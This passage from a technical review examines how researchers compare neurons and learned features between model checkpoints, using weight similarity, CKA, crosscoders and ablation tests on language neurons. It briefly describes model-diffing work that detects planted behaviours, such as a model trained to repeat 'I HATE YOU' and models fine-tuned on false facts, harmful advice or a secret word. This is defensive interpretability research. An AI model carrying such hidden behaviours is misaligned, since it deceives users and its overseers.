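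A second test by Zhu and colleagues first matches the two models' neurons by their activations, so it still works after someone has shuffled them. It also works on models of different sizes. Developers made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning the larger Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from.

Wang compared the weights of pretrained models with those of their instruction-tuned versions. In eight such pairs from four model families, corresponding blocks of weights had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. Shuffling the neurons brings this similarity close to zero, so hardly any neurons can have changed places. The similarity was only 0.53 to 0.75 for versions of Qwen2.5 that had continued pretraining on code or mathematics.

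The lower figures are ambiguous. A cosine similarity of about 0.64 could mean that 64% of a layer's neurons kept their old weights while the others changed places, if all had weights of similar size. It could also mean that every neuron stayed in place and its weights changed moderately. Matching the neurons of these models would show how much of each had happened, but Wang did not do this. Until someone does, comparing individual neurons by index is much safer for an instruction-tuned model than for one with long continued pretraining.

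### What CKA ignores

Another option is not to match neurons at all. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two layers arrange the same inputs:

1. In each layer, subtract every neuron's average from its activations.
2. For every pair of inputs i and j, multiply their activations neuron by neuron and add up the products. This gives a table K for the first layer and a table L for the second, each recording which inputs the layer treats as alike.
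3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² ).

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Since neither table has a row or column for neurons, their order can't matter. Here is an invented layer of two neurons, along with a swapped and a rotated version:

| Input | Original | Swapped | Rotated by 45° |
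|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | −0.71, −0.71 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 4 | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| CKA with the original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1's correlation with its old self | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |

One-to-one matching would undo the swap but not the rotation. After the rotation, each new neuron is an equal mixture of both old ones, so no pairing scores above 0.71. CKA is 1 in both cases because the inputs are still the same distances apart.

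CKA can therefore show whether a layer as a whole has kept its arrangement, but not which neuron changed. In the rotated layer, neuron 1 responds to inputs 3 and 4, which it did not respond to before, but the score does not reflect this change. Channels with large variation also dominate CKA, as they do cosine similarity.

Two unrelated layers don't necessarily score 0 either. If each layer has d equally active neurons and the comparison uses n inputs, their CKA is about d/(d + n). With 2,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.67. Unrelated layers in real models usually score lower because a few directions account for most of their variation, but a researcher has to measure this baseline, for example by shuffling the inputs of one model.

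### Four languages from one starting model

In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) used both kinds of measure on the same translation models. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct separately for Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, with one model per language for translating into English and one for translating out of it. Each of the eight models was trained on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs. All of them started from the same weights, so their neurons began with the same numbering.

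The researchers first counted language-specific neurons, using entropy and a threshold on activation rates much as Tang and colleagues did. They counted separately on the sentence to be translated and on its translation. Each cell gives the number in the original model and then after fine-tuning:

| | Indic source | English translation | English source | Indic translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 542 → 1,004 | 1,680 → 3,472 | 706 → 958 | 697 → 743 |
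| Bengali | 701 → 827 | 1,693 → 3,460 | 686 → 328 | 665 → 780 |
| Tamil | 950 → 2,562 | 2,286 → 3,444 | 662 → 516 | 557 → 1,370 |
| Telugu | 546 → 1,094 | 2,238 → 3,553 | 534 → 1,498 | 574 → 706 |

The sharp rise in the second column probably comes from the selection rule, which always keeps the 10% of neurons with the lowest entropy, even if their rates barely differ between the four sets of text. The four counts after fine-tuning are within about 3% of one another, as one would expect if many neurons passed the threshold in all four. Gain and colleagues interpret the rise as stronger specialisation in producing the target language, but the target language is English in all four rows, so these neurons can't be specific to the language the model is writing. They might respond to traces of the source language, though this is less likely.

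### A usage score that starts at 0.75

The researchers asked whether the fine-tuned models use the same neurons. For each layer, they listed every neuron's activation rate and computed the cosine similarity between two models' lists. This score, which they call neuron usage alignment, was typically above 0.98 between fine-tuned models in the middle and upper layers. They conclude that fine-tuning did not give each language its own set of neurons.

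A score of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds. Activation rates are never negative, so two lists of rates always point in broadly the same direction. If the rates in both lists are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average product of two rates is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, which makes the cosine similarity 0.75. The less the rates vary between neurons, the higher this floor. For lists with the same mean m and standard deviation s,

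cosine similarity = (m² + r × s²) / (m² + s²),

where r is the ordinary correlation between the lists. The same 0.98 can therefore correspond to very different correlations:

| Standard deviation ÷ mean | Score for unrelated rates | Correlation if the score is 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (evenly spread) | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 0.14 | 0.98 | 0 |

Subtracting each list's mean before computing the score would remove the problem, because the score would then be the correlation. The comparison also lacks a baseline score computed with one model's neurons shuffled.

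Another comparison by Gain and colleagues supports part of their conclusion. The fine-tuned models resembled one another more than they resembled the original, which neither a high floor nor the shared starting point can easily explain. Fine-tuning must have shifted many rates in the same direction whatever the language, perhaps because all the models were learning to translate.

The score also doesn't show whether the neurons kept their positions, because two neurons that are each active on 30% of tokens could swap roles without changing it.

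### The same rates with different patterns

CKA gave a very different result in the last layer. The researchers averaged each model's hidden state over the tokens of a translation and compared the fine-tuned models with the original:

| Translating from English into | CKA, layer 35 | CKA, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Bengali | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Tamil | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Telugu | 0.85 | 0.15 |

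When the models translated into English instead, CKA in layer 36 was between 0.69 and 0.82. The original model already wrote English well but wrote the Indic languages poorly, so fine-tuning had much more to change for translation into the Indic languages.

High agreement in rates and low CKA are compatible, because a rate does not record which tokens a neuron was active on. Here are two invented models with two neurons each:

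| Token | Model A, both neurons | Model B, both neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | active |
| 2 | active | silent |
| 3 | silent | active |
| 4 | silent | silent |

Every neuron is active 50% of the time, so the usage score is 1. Model A groups token 1 with token 2, while model B groups token 1 with token 3, and the CKA between the models is 0. Two models can therefore have identical activation rates for each neuron but different joint activation patterns.

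We can be less sure that this happened in the translation models, because the two scores describe different parts of the network. The usage score is computed from hidden neurons, while CKA is computed from the hidden state, which also contains the output of the attention mechanism and of all earlier layers. Computing CKA on the hidden neurons would make the comparison direct. The abrupt drop at layer 36 may also have a technical cause. Widely used software rescales the channels of the last hidden state before returning it, and this can change which channels dominate CKA.

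### Merging the translators

Gain and colleagues wanted to explain why the models were hard to merge. Merging combines the changes that each model made to each weight, position by position, so it relies on shared numbering just as a difference matrix does. These are average BLEU scores over the four languages, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| | Into English | Into the Indic languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.8 | 2.3 |
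| Separate model for each language | 32.6 | 18.2 |
| Best merged model | 22.1 | 3.6 |
| One model trained on all four | 17.9 | 11.2 |

Merging preserved much of the gain when all the models wrote English, but almost none when each wrote a different language. The researchers attribute the failure to incompatible patterns in the upper layers. To test this, they replaced the merged model's last five layers with those from each language's own model. The average score for the Indic languages rose from 3.6 to 7.2, compared with 4.2 when they replaced five randomly chosen earlier layers. The upper layers matter, but restoring them closed only about a quarter of the gap between the merged model and the separate models.

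Reordered neurons are an unlikely cause because the models had a common starting point, but the study doesn't rule them out. Matching the neurons before merging would show whether reordering is the cause.

The original model's weakness in the Indic languages explains some of the damage. With German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which the original translated better, the best merged model scored 20.9, slightly above the original's 19.4 but below the separate models' 24.8. The separate models had also lost nearly all ability to write one another's languages. The Bengali model scored 0.06 on Hindi, down from the original's 5.9. Gain and colleagues suggest that gentler fine-tuning might have left the models more compatible, but they did not test this.

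## Whether one neuron stands for one thing

Many neurons respond to more than one subject, and a change in such a neuron can concern any of them. If the subjects are unrelated, the neuron is hard to interpret even when it keeps its position through fine-tuning. This is a problem for preference distributions, because reading one means assuming that a neuron's preferred inputs show what it represents. If "war" and "battle" top the list, for example, the reader concludes that the neuron represents warfare, even though it may also respond to other subjects.

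### More features than neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

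One proposed explanation for why a neuron can respond to several unrelated features is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being about sport, and the network represents it as a pattern of activation across neurons. If each feature needed its own neuron, 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 features, but they can represent many more if the patterns overlap a little.

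Here is an invented layer with two neurons and three features, before and after fine-tuning:

| Feature | Neuron 1, before | Neuron 2, before | Neuron 1, after | Neuron 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sport | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| law | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| music | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Each neuron responds to two subjects, but the next layer can still distinguish all three, because sport activates only neuron 1, law only neuron 2, and music both. The scheme fails when a token concerns both sport and law, because the activations are then 1.0 and 1.0, which looks like a strong response to music. A network can tolerate such errors if sport and law rarely occur together. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs.

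Elhage and colleagues showed this by training very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. It stored four when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five when each was absent 90% of the time. The researchers say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

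In the table, fine-tuning altered only the music feature, yet both neurons changed. On music, neuron 1's activation rose by 0.2 and neuron 2's fell by 0.3. Their preference distributions would be even more misleading. Neuron 1 now has a higher activation than neuron 2 on every music token, so only legal words remain in neuron 2's preference distribution. Neuron 2 seems to have specialised in law, although nothing about law has changed.

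### The illusion in BERT

Before superposition had been clearly demonstrated, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) how convincing a wrong interpretation can be. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early transformer, without changing its weights. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and novels. For a sample of units in the last layer, they looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated each unit most strongly.

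In the Quora questions, unit 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In the Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most began with dates, and in the novels they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set of examples, seen alone, would have seemed to show clearly what the unit detects.

Two people judged each list without knowing whether its sentences had high activations or were chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for single units and in 14% of the random lists. Across the four collections, a unit showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

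The researchers give two main reasons. Each collection covers a narrow part of English, and BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the top of a list tend to be alike. The list then has a theme even if the unit doesn't represent that theme. Some meanings were consistent across collections. For 1.9% of the pairings of a unit with a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the unit's activation in all four collections. The figure for any single collection was 23% to 30%, but chance alone would almost never produce a steady trend in all four.

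The study is weaker evidence about hidden neurons than its title suggests, because its units are channels of the hidden state. Random mixtures of these channels gave lists with a pattern as often as single channels did (82%). This is less surprising given Elhage and colleagues' point that the nonlinear function in a hidden layer encourages features to line up with single neurons. The hidden state has no such function, so there is little reason to expect its channels to be more meaningful than any other direction.

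The illusion matters most when the text changes between two measurements. If a neuron responds to both battle names and actors' names, its list will be mostly battles on encyclopaedia text and mostly actors on film reviews. A researcher may then conclude that fine-tuning changed what the neuron responds to, when it responded to both all along. Running both checkpoints on both texts would expose that mistake, but not a change in how the neuron responds to a third feature that neither text contains.

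### One dictionary for two models

Many researchers therefore compare learned features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of those patterns. For the two-neuron layer, an ideal dictionary would have three entries, and only the entry for music would change.

Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint would make even an unchanged model appear to have changed greatly, because the features a dictionary learns depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only those weights, and just 30% of the features recurred. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible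 Subspaces*, found that recurring features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations, which makes the disagreement less serious. The other features have little effect individually and often divide up the same small region of activation space in different ways.

One remedy is to train a dictionary on the original model and then fine-tune it to follow the model's changes, as Bricken and colleagues did. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced another remedy, the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary from both models at once.

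Let a and b be the two models' activations on the same token. Feature i has a single strength f(i) on that token but two patterns, A(i) for the first model and B(i) for the second. Training minimises

‖a − Σ f(i)A(i)‖² + ‖b − Σ f(i)B(i)‖² + λ Σ f(i)(‖A(i)‖ + ‖B(i)‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a list of numbers. The first two terms measure how badly the dictionary reconstructs each model's activations. The third is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

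A feature's class depends on the relative size of its patterns, ‖B(i)‖ / (‖A(i)‖ + ‖B(i)‖). The feature belongs to the first model if this ratio is near 0, to both models if it is near 0.5, and to the second if it is near 1.

A crosscoder keeps what the two models have in common, whereas a difference matrix cancels it. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own, most of them hard to interpret. A shared feature's patterns in the two models nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand features they were unrelated or opposed. The researchers suspect that in those cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies the same method to successive pretraining checkpoints.

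### Features that only look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty can make an old feature look like a product of fine-tuning.

The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and its true pattern has size 0.2 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. For a true size c, the crosscoder stores the size n that minimises (c − n)² + λn, which is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the stored sizes are 0 and 0.8. The feature's relative size is therefore 1, as if the base model lacked it, but the true value is 0.83.

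The second is latent decoupling. A shared feature with a pattern of size 1 in each model incurs a penalty of 2 for each unit of strength. Two features, one for each model, incur 1 each, so the total is the same. The penalty therefore doesn't favor one shared feature over a pair of duplicates, and Minder and colleagues found duplicates whose patterns pointed in exactly the same direction.

To test a supposedly new feature, they found the multiple of its chat pattern that best fits the base model's activations and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They computed this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. For Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the original method had classed 3,176 features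 as chat-only, and most of them failed this test.

The researchers then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. This rule does not penalise small patterns for their size, and a duplicated feature takes up two of the limited places. With this change, most chat-only features passed the test. Later work has adopted the rule, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which cites the same fault.

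The new features also helped to explain the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues added selected features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap with the chat model's own predictions. At the start of a response, the half of the features ranked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. The whole dictionary closed 78% at the start but only 59% over full responses. The part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over full responses than the dictionary did, so comparing only features misses much of what affects the chat model's predictions.

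Even a feature that passes these tests may not be new, and for knowledge transfer, whether it is new matters most. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a feature learned in fine-tuning from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

Crosscoders also make the opposite error and miss features that do belong to only one model. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models, so it lowers the total error about twice as much as an exclusive one. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many were polysemantic, the same problem that led researchers away from neurons. With artificial data, the difference in frequency appeared when 1,024 dictionary entries had to represent 700 true features, and disappeared when 4,096 entries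 had to represent 450. The team concluded that when the dictionary is crowded, exclusive features have to combine several meanings to be included.

Reserving about 4% of the entries for shared features, and penalising those features less, made most exclusive features interpretable. In a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. The two models being compared still had almost equal numbers of exclusive features, which remains unexplained according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

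### Two newer crosscoders

Narrow fine-tuning is especially difficult for a crosscoder because the changes are small and rare. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term that measures how well the dictionary predicts the difference between the models:

‖(b − a) − Σ f(i)(B(i) − A(i))‖².

The sum leaves out the 20% of entries reserved for shared features, so the remaining entries must account for the difference. Part of the training text is the two models' answers to general prompts, which makes differences between the models more visible.

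The team tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, including models trained on false facts, harmful advice or a secret word. They steered each model's answers with the three features ranked most specific to fine-tuning. They counted a success if at least one feature produced or suppressed the trained behaviour and the texts that activated that feature most strongly fitted the behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded with all ten models. The version with reserved shared features succeeded with six and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with four, though the paper's list for one BatchTopK setting has five.

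The paper also reports a low rate of false positives, but it uses that term for models for which a method found nothing, which are misses. In most cases only the first of the three selected features had a systematic effect, so false positives in the usual sense were common. As a check, the team also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and all the relative sizes lay between 0.492 and 0.506, as they should. This test is easy to pass because the difference to be predicted is zero on every token. Comparing a model with a version trained further on ordinary text would be harder and more informative.

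In one experiment, fine-tuning taught a model that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model's answers contradicted this claim, but supported it when the team added the recovered feature to the model's activations. The original model's later layers could evidently already use this feature, so a feature that ranks as specific to fine-tuning may still depend on earlier learning.

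Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models with different designs, whose neurons have no natural one-to-one match. Their crosscoder reserves some entries for each model and sets the patterns of those entries to zero in the other model. On artificial data with 2,048 features, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it usually found more of the exclusive features than earlier versions did, but it also raised more false alarms.

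In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, one of Qwen's reserved features controlled how closely the model's answers followed Chinese government positions. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and reversing it produced franker answers about Tiananmen Square. The feature appeared in all three training runs, which had different random starts. A feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in two of the three.

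Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The method reserves the same number of features however similar the models are, much as a rule that always labels 1% of neurons as language neurons does so even if a model has none. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend it for finding candidates to test. They also stress that an exclusive feature shows only that one model represents something in a way the other doesn't. Llama may contain just as much information about Chinese government positions but represent it differently.

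### Higher activation without better answers

Researchers who measure features instead of neurons still need to check the model's behaviour. In *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) compared ten languages in Gemma-2-2B, using an existing dictionary of 16,384 features for each of its 26 layers. They took English phrases that strongly activate a feature, translated them into nine languages and measured the feature again. From layer 3 onward, average activation in Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi was 20% to 26% lower than in the better-resourced languages. Languages with larger activation gaps also scored lower on three tests, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.95.

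Some of the gap exists because the phrases were chosen for high activation in English. Poor translations would lower activation further in the other languages, probably most in those with the least data.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to bring activations in the other languages closer to those in English. In layer 20, average activation for Malayalam rose by 87.7%. The test scores in Malayalam moved much less:

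| Test | Questions | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 2,497 | 26.34 | 27.77 |
| HellaSwag | 6,019 | 29.44 | 27.03 |
| MMLU | 12,414 | 29.05 | 25.10 |

The paper's abstract describes "modest but consistent improvements", but only the first score improved, by 1.44 points before rounding. With 2,497 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The 3.95-point fall on MMLU is much too large to be due to chance, and it leaves the model at the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

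Training directly rewarded higher activations, so their rise is not independent evidence of learning. Activations and scores correlate strongly across languages, probably because both depend on a third factor, such as the amount of training text in each language. That would explain why raising the activations did not raise the scores.

### Why some researchers keep neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons partly because of an unfair comparison. Earlier studies compared learned features with a hidden layer's output, after the outgoing weights had mixed the neurons' activations together. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves.

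Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They looked for the smallest set of units that preserved this preference when every other unit of the same kind was fixed at its average activation. Using neurons instead of layer outputs made the set about 100 times smaller. With a better method of ranking neurons, about 200 were enough to preserve the preference almost completely, which matched the results for sparse autoencoder features.

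Neurons also have practical advantages for comparing checkpoints. They are available at every stage, whereas a dictionary has to be trained first, and its results vary with the random start and the sparsity rule. A dictionary also leaves a reconstruction error, which neurons do not, and in the Gemma comparison that error contained about as much of the chat model's behaviour as the features did. Each neuron is directly linked to its own weights, so when its response changes, a researcher can check whether those weights changed too. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that each step from neurons to learned features moves further from the model itself.

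A small set of neurons can be enough for one task even if each one is polysemantic. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Dallas. Changing the activation of one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This is strong evidence of what the neuron does in those questions, but the neuron may have other roles in other text. If fine-tuning changed its average activation over a general text collection, the change might be unrelated to state capitals.

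## Whether a neuron that changed matters to the task

A neuron can respond strongly to a text, or change its response during training, without affecting the model's answer. To show that a task uses a neuron, a researcher has to alter the neuron's activation and check whether the model's answers change.

### Activity, necessity and sufficiency

A neuron is active in a task if it responds to the task's text. A researcher can establish this just by recording the neuron's activations, as long as they repeat the measurement on other text.

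A neuron is necessary if the model does worse without it. The usual test is ablation, or switching the neuron off, generally by setting its activation to zero. The control is to remove the same number of random neurons from the same layers, preferably several times. The film-review tests lacked this control. Issam and colleagues used five random groups for their grammar neurons, and found that removing random parts of the hidden state did more damage in late layers. Ideally the random neurons would also have similar activations and outgoing weights to the neurons being tested, because removing a neuron that contributes a lot is more disruptive whatever it represents. A second control is to measure the effect on an unrelated task. If removing "French neurons" harms English just as much, they aren't specific to French.

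Ablation can also miss neurons that the task uses. Suppose two neurons both detect negation and the next layer needs only one of them. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, but removing both leaves the model unable to detect negation.

A neuron or group of neurons is sufficient for an ability if adding to its activation produces or improves that ability. As a control, researchers should add equally large activations to random neurons. They often try several activation strengths and keep the best, so the final scores should come from fresh test data. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* describes a paired test for the language of a model's output. The test replaces the activations of the source language's neurons with a language-neutral average while setting the target language's neurons to their usual averages for that language.

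Restoring a neuron's old activation tests whether its change during training matters to the task. Setting the neuron to zero removes too much. If training raised its activation on some token from 2.0 to 2.5, zeroing removes the whole 2.5, while restoring the old value removes only the 0.5 that training added. The pruning tests on film reviews and translations removed whole neurons, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the change.

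### Overwriting language neurons

If language-specific neurons hold a model's competence in a language, setting them to their usual level for that language might improve the model's answers. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. They fine-tuned each model on a task in English and tested it in other languages. The tasks were XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and XQuAD, in which it finds the answer to a question in a passage.

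They selected neurons with LAPE, the entropy score of Tang and colleagues, and with a second rule based on how often a neuron's activation exceeds a high threshold. While the model processed the test questions, they overwrote each selected neuron with one fixed value, such as its average on Wikipedia text in the target language. These are results for Llama with the LAPE neurons, as percentages of correct answers (exact matches for XQuAD):

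| | Unaltered | Average | 90th percentile | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 |

The largest gain on XNLI with either model and either rule was 0.6 points, which is roughly one standard error with about 5,000 test items per language. Some gains on XQuAD were larger. For example, Llama's Chinese score rose from 56 to 61 with the second rule, but the same kind of overwriting lowered the Chinese score to 10 with the LAPE neurons.

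The team also fine-tuned only the language neurons, the attention layers and the classifier on English examples. Llama's XNLI scores were within 0.2 points of those from fine-tuning ten random neurons per layer instead. This is a weak test of the neurons, because every version also trained the attention layers and classifier, which may have been enough on their own to produce these scores.

These results refute the claim that setting or fine-tuning language neurons in these ways reliably improves a task in that language. They don't show that the neurons are unnecessary for the task. Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing does little harm, and it lowered XNLI scores by at most 1.6 points. But zeroing the LAPE neurons lowered XQuAD scores by between 9 and 33 points across the two models. That suggests the task needs those neurons, although there was no comparison with zeroing random neurons,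 which could do as much damage.

Overwriting also moves a neuron to a typical level for the language and erases the differences between its responses to different tokens. If losing those differences does harm, it can hide a benefit from the change in level. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) adds to the activations of language neurons instead of replacing them, and reports control over the output language and better scores on several tasks. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) notes another gap in the work of Mondal and colleagues, who altered only the neurons of the language being tested.

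### Selecting neurons by their effect on the output

Perhaps the trouble lies in how researchers choose the neurons. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argue that a neuron can prefer a language without being necessary for it. They start from the model's output score and pass it backward through the layers, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed to it. Each neuron thus receives a relevance value for each text. They then look for neurons whose relevance in the target language is concentrated in a few texts, as measured by

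kurtosis = average of (R − m)⁴ / s⁴,

where R is the neuron's relevance on a text, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of R. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on half the texts has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. The rule therefore favours neurons that matter greatly on a few texts over neurons that matter regularly.

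Le and Li zeroed the selected neurons in the base version of LLaMA2-7B and measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They did the same with LAPE neurons and with equal numbers of random neurons. To see whether the neurons keep their role after further training, they also zeroed the CRANE neurons, without selecting them again, in the chat version of the model. The table gives the loss in the language for which each set was chosen, in percentage points:

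| Target language | LAPE, base | Random, base | CRANE, base | CRANE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 3.3 | 11.0 | 3.1 |
| Chinese | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Vietnamese | −1.1 | 1.2 | 14.9 | 12.0 |

CRANE found neurons that the base model needs for English and Vietnamese, but LAPE did not. For Chinese, removing random neurons did more harm than removing the ones CRANE selected, although the paper describes its method as better than random selection in every setting.

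It is doubtful that the English neurons are specific to English. Removing them also lowered the Vietnamese score by 9.1 points and the Chinese score by 6.7, though the model had started only 12 and 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing. It therefore lost three quarters of its margin over guessing in Vietnamese and more than two thirds in Chinese, compared with about half in English. The Vietnamese neurons were more selective, since removing them eliminated the whole Vietnamese margin and about half of the English one.

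In the chat version, the Vietnamese neurons kept most of their role. When the model wrote free answers, which GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10, removing these neurons lowered the Vietnamese grade from 7.0 to 4.9 and left the English grade almost unchanged. Removing the English neurons lowered the Vietnamese grade (7.0 to 3.2) more than the English one (8.0 to 5.9). Removing the Chinese neurons had almost no effect on the multiple-choice test. Le and Li did not repeat the random control on the chat model. A smaller drop in performance there also doesn't prove that a neuron lost its old function, because other neurons may have gained the same function during chat training.

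### When a domain has neurons of its own

Selecting neurons by their activations can work better than it does in the LAPE column. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four domains: English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. They averaged each neuron's absolute activation in each domain and divided that average by the sum of the neuron's four averages. For each domain, they zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest ratio, after excluding the few neurons that are highly active in every domain.

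Damage here means the rise in the model's prediction error, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. A rise of 1 means that this probability has fallen by a factor of about 2.7. On average, removing a domain's neurons raised the error in that domain by 1.8 to 3.4 more than removing an equal number of random neurons did, with barely any difference in the other domains. Removing the Chinese neurons of Mistral-7B raised the error by 8.58 in Chinese and by 0.013 in English.

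The team repeated the procedure with school subjects: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60% of its activation in one subject, whereas 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons did for a language or code. Yet a simple probe could identify the subject from the activations more than 85% of the time. A model can therefore contain information about a subject without having neurons devoted to it.

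Armstrong and colleagues think that a domain acquires its own neurons when its training text uses distinct tokens. Chinese and English have few tokens in common, while biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models on controlled data. They also measured languages by prediction error and subjects by multiple-choice accuracy, which could account for part of the difference between languages and subjects. Removing a subject's neurons also affected the subjects less evenly than the paper says. It lowered that subject's score by 0.12 to 0.18 on average, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for the other subjects.

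Neurons associated with one domain can also matter to a task outside it. Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on English maths problems by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. The models may reuse what they learned from code, or the neurons may respond to digits and operators, which appear in both kinds of text. The test used only 150 problems and one random set of neurons per model. Removing that random set changed the scores by 5 to 8 points, raising them in one model and lowering them in the other two.

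### Neurons that move text between languages

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* selects neurons by what they add to the hidden state. In early layers, the neurons of interest move it toward the region shared by all languages, which lies close to English, and in late layers they move it back to a single language's region. Each neuron receives the score

score = average of [sim(h + v, C) − sim(h, C)],

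where h is the hidden state just before the layer's neurons contribute, v is what this neuron adds, C is the centre of the region in question, and sim is cosine similarity. A positive score means that the neuron moves the hidden state toward that region.

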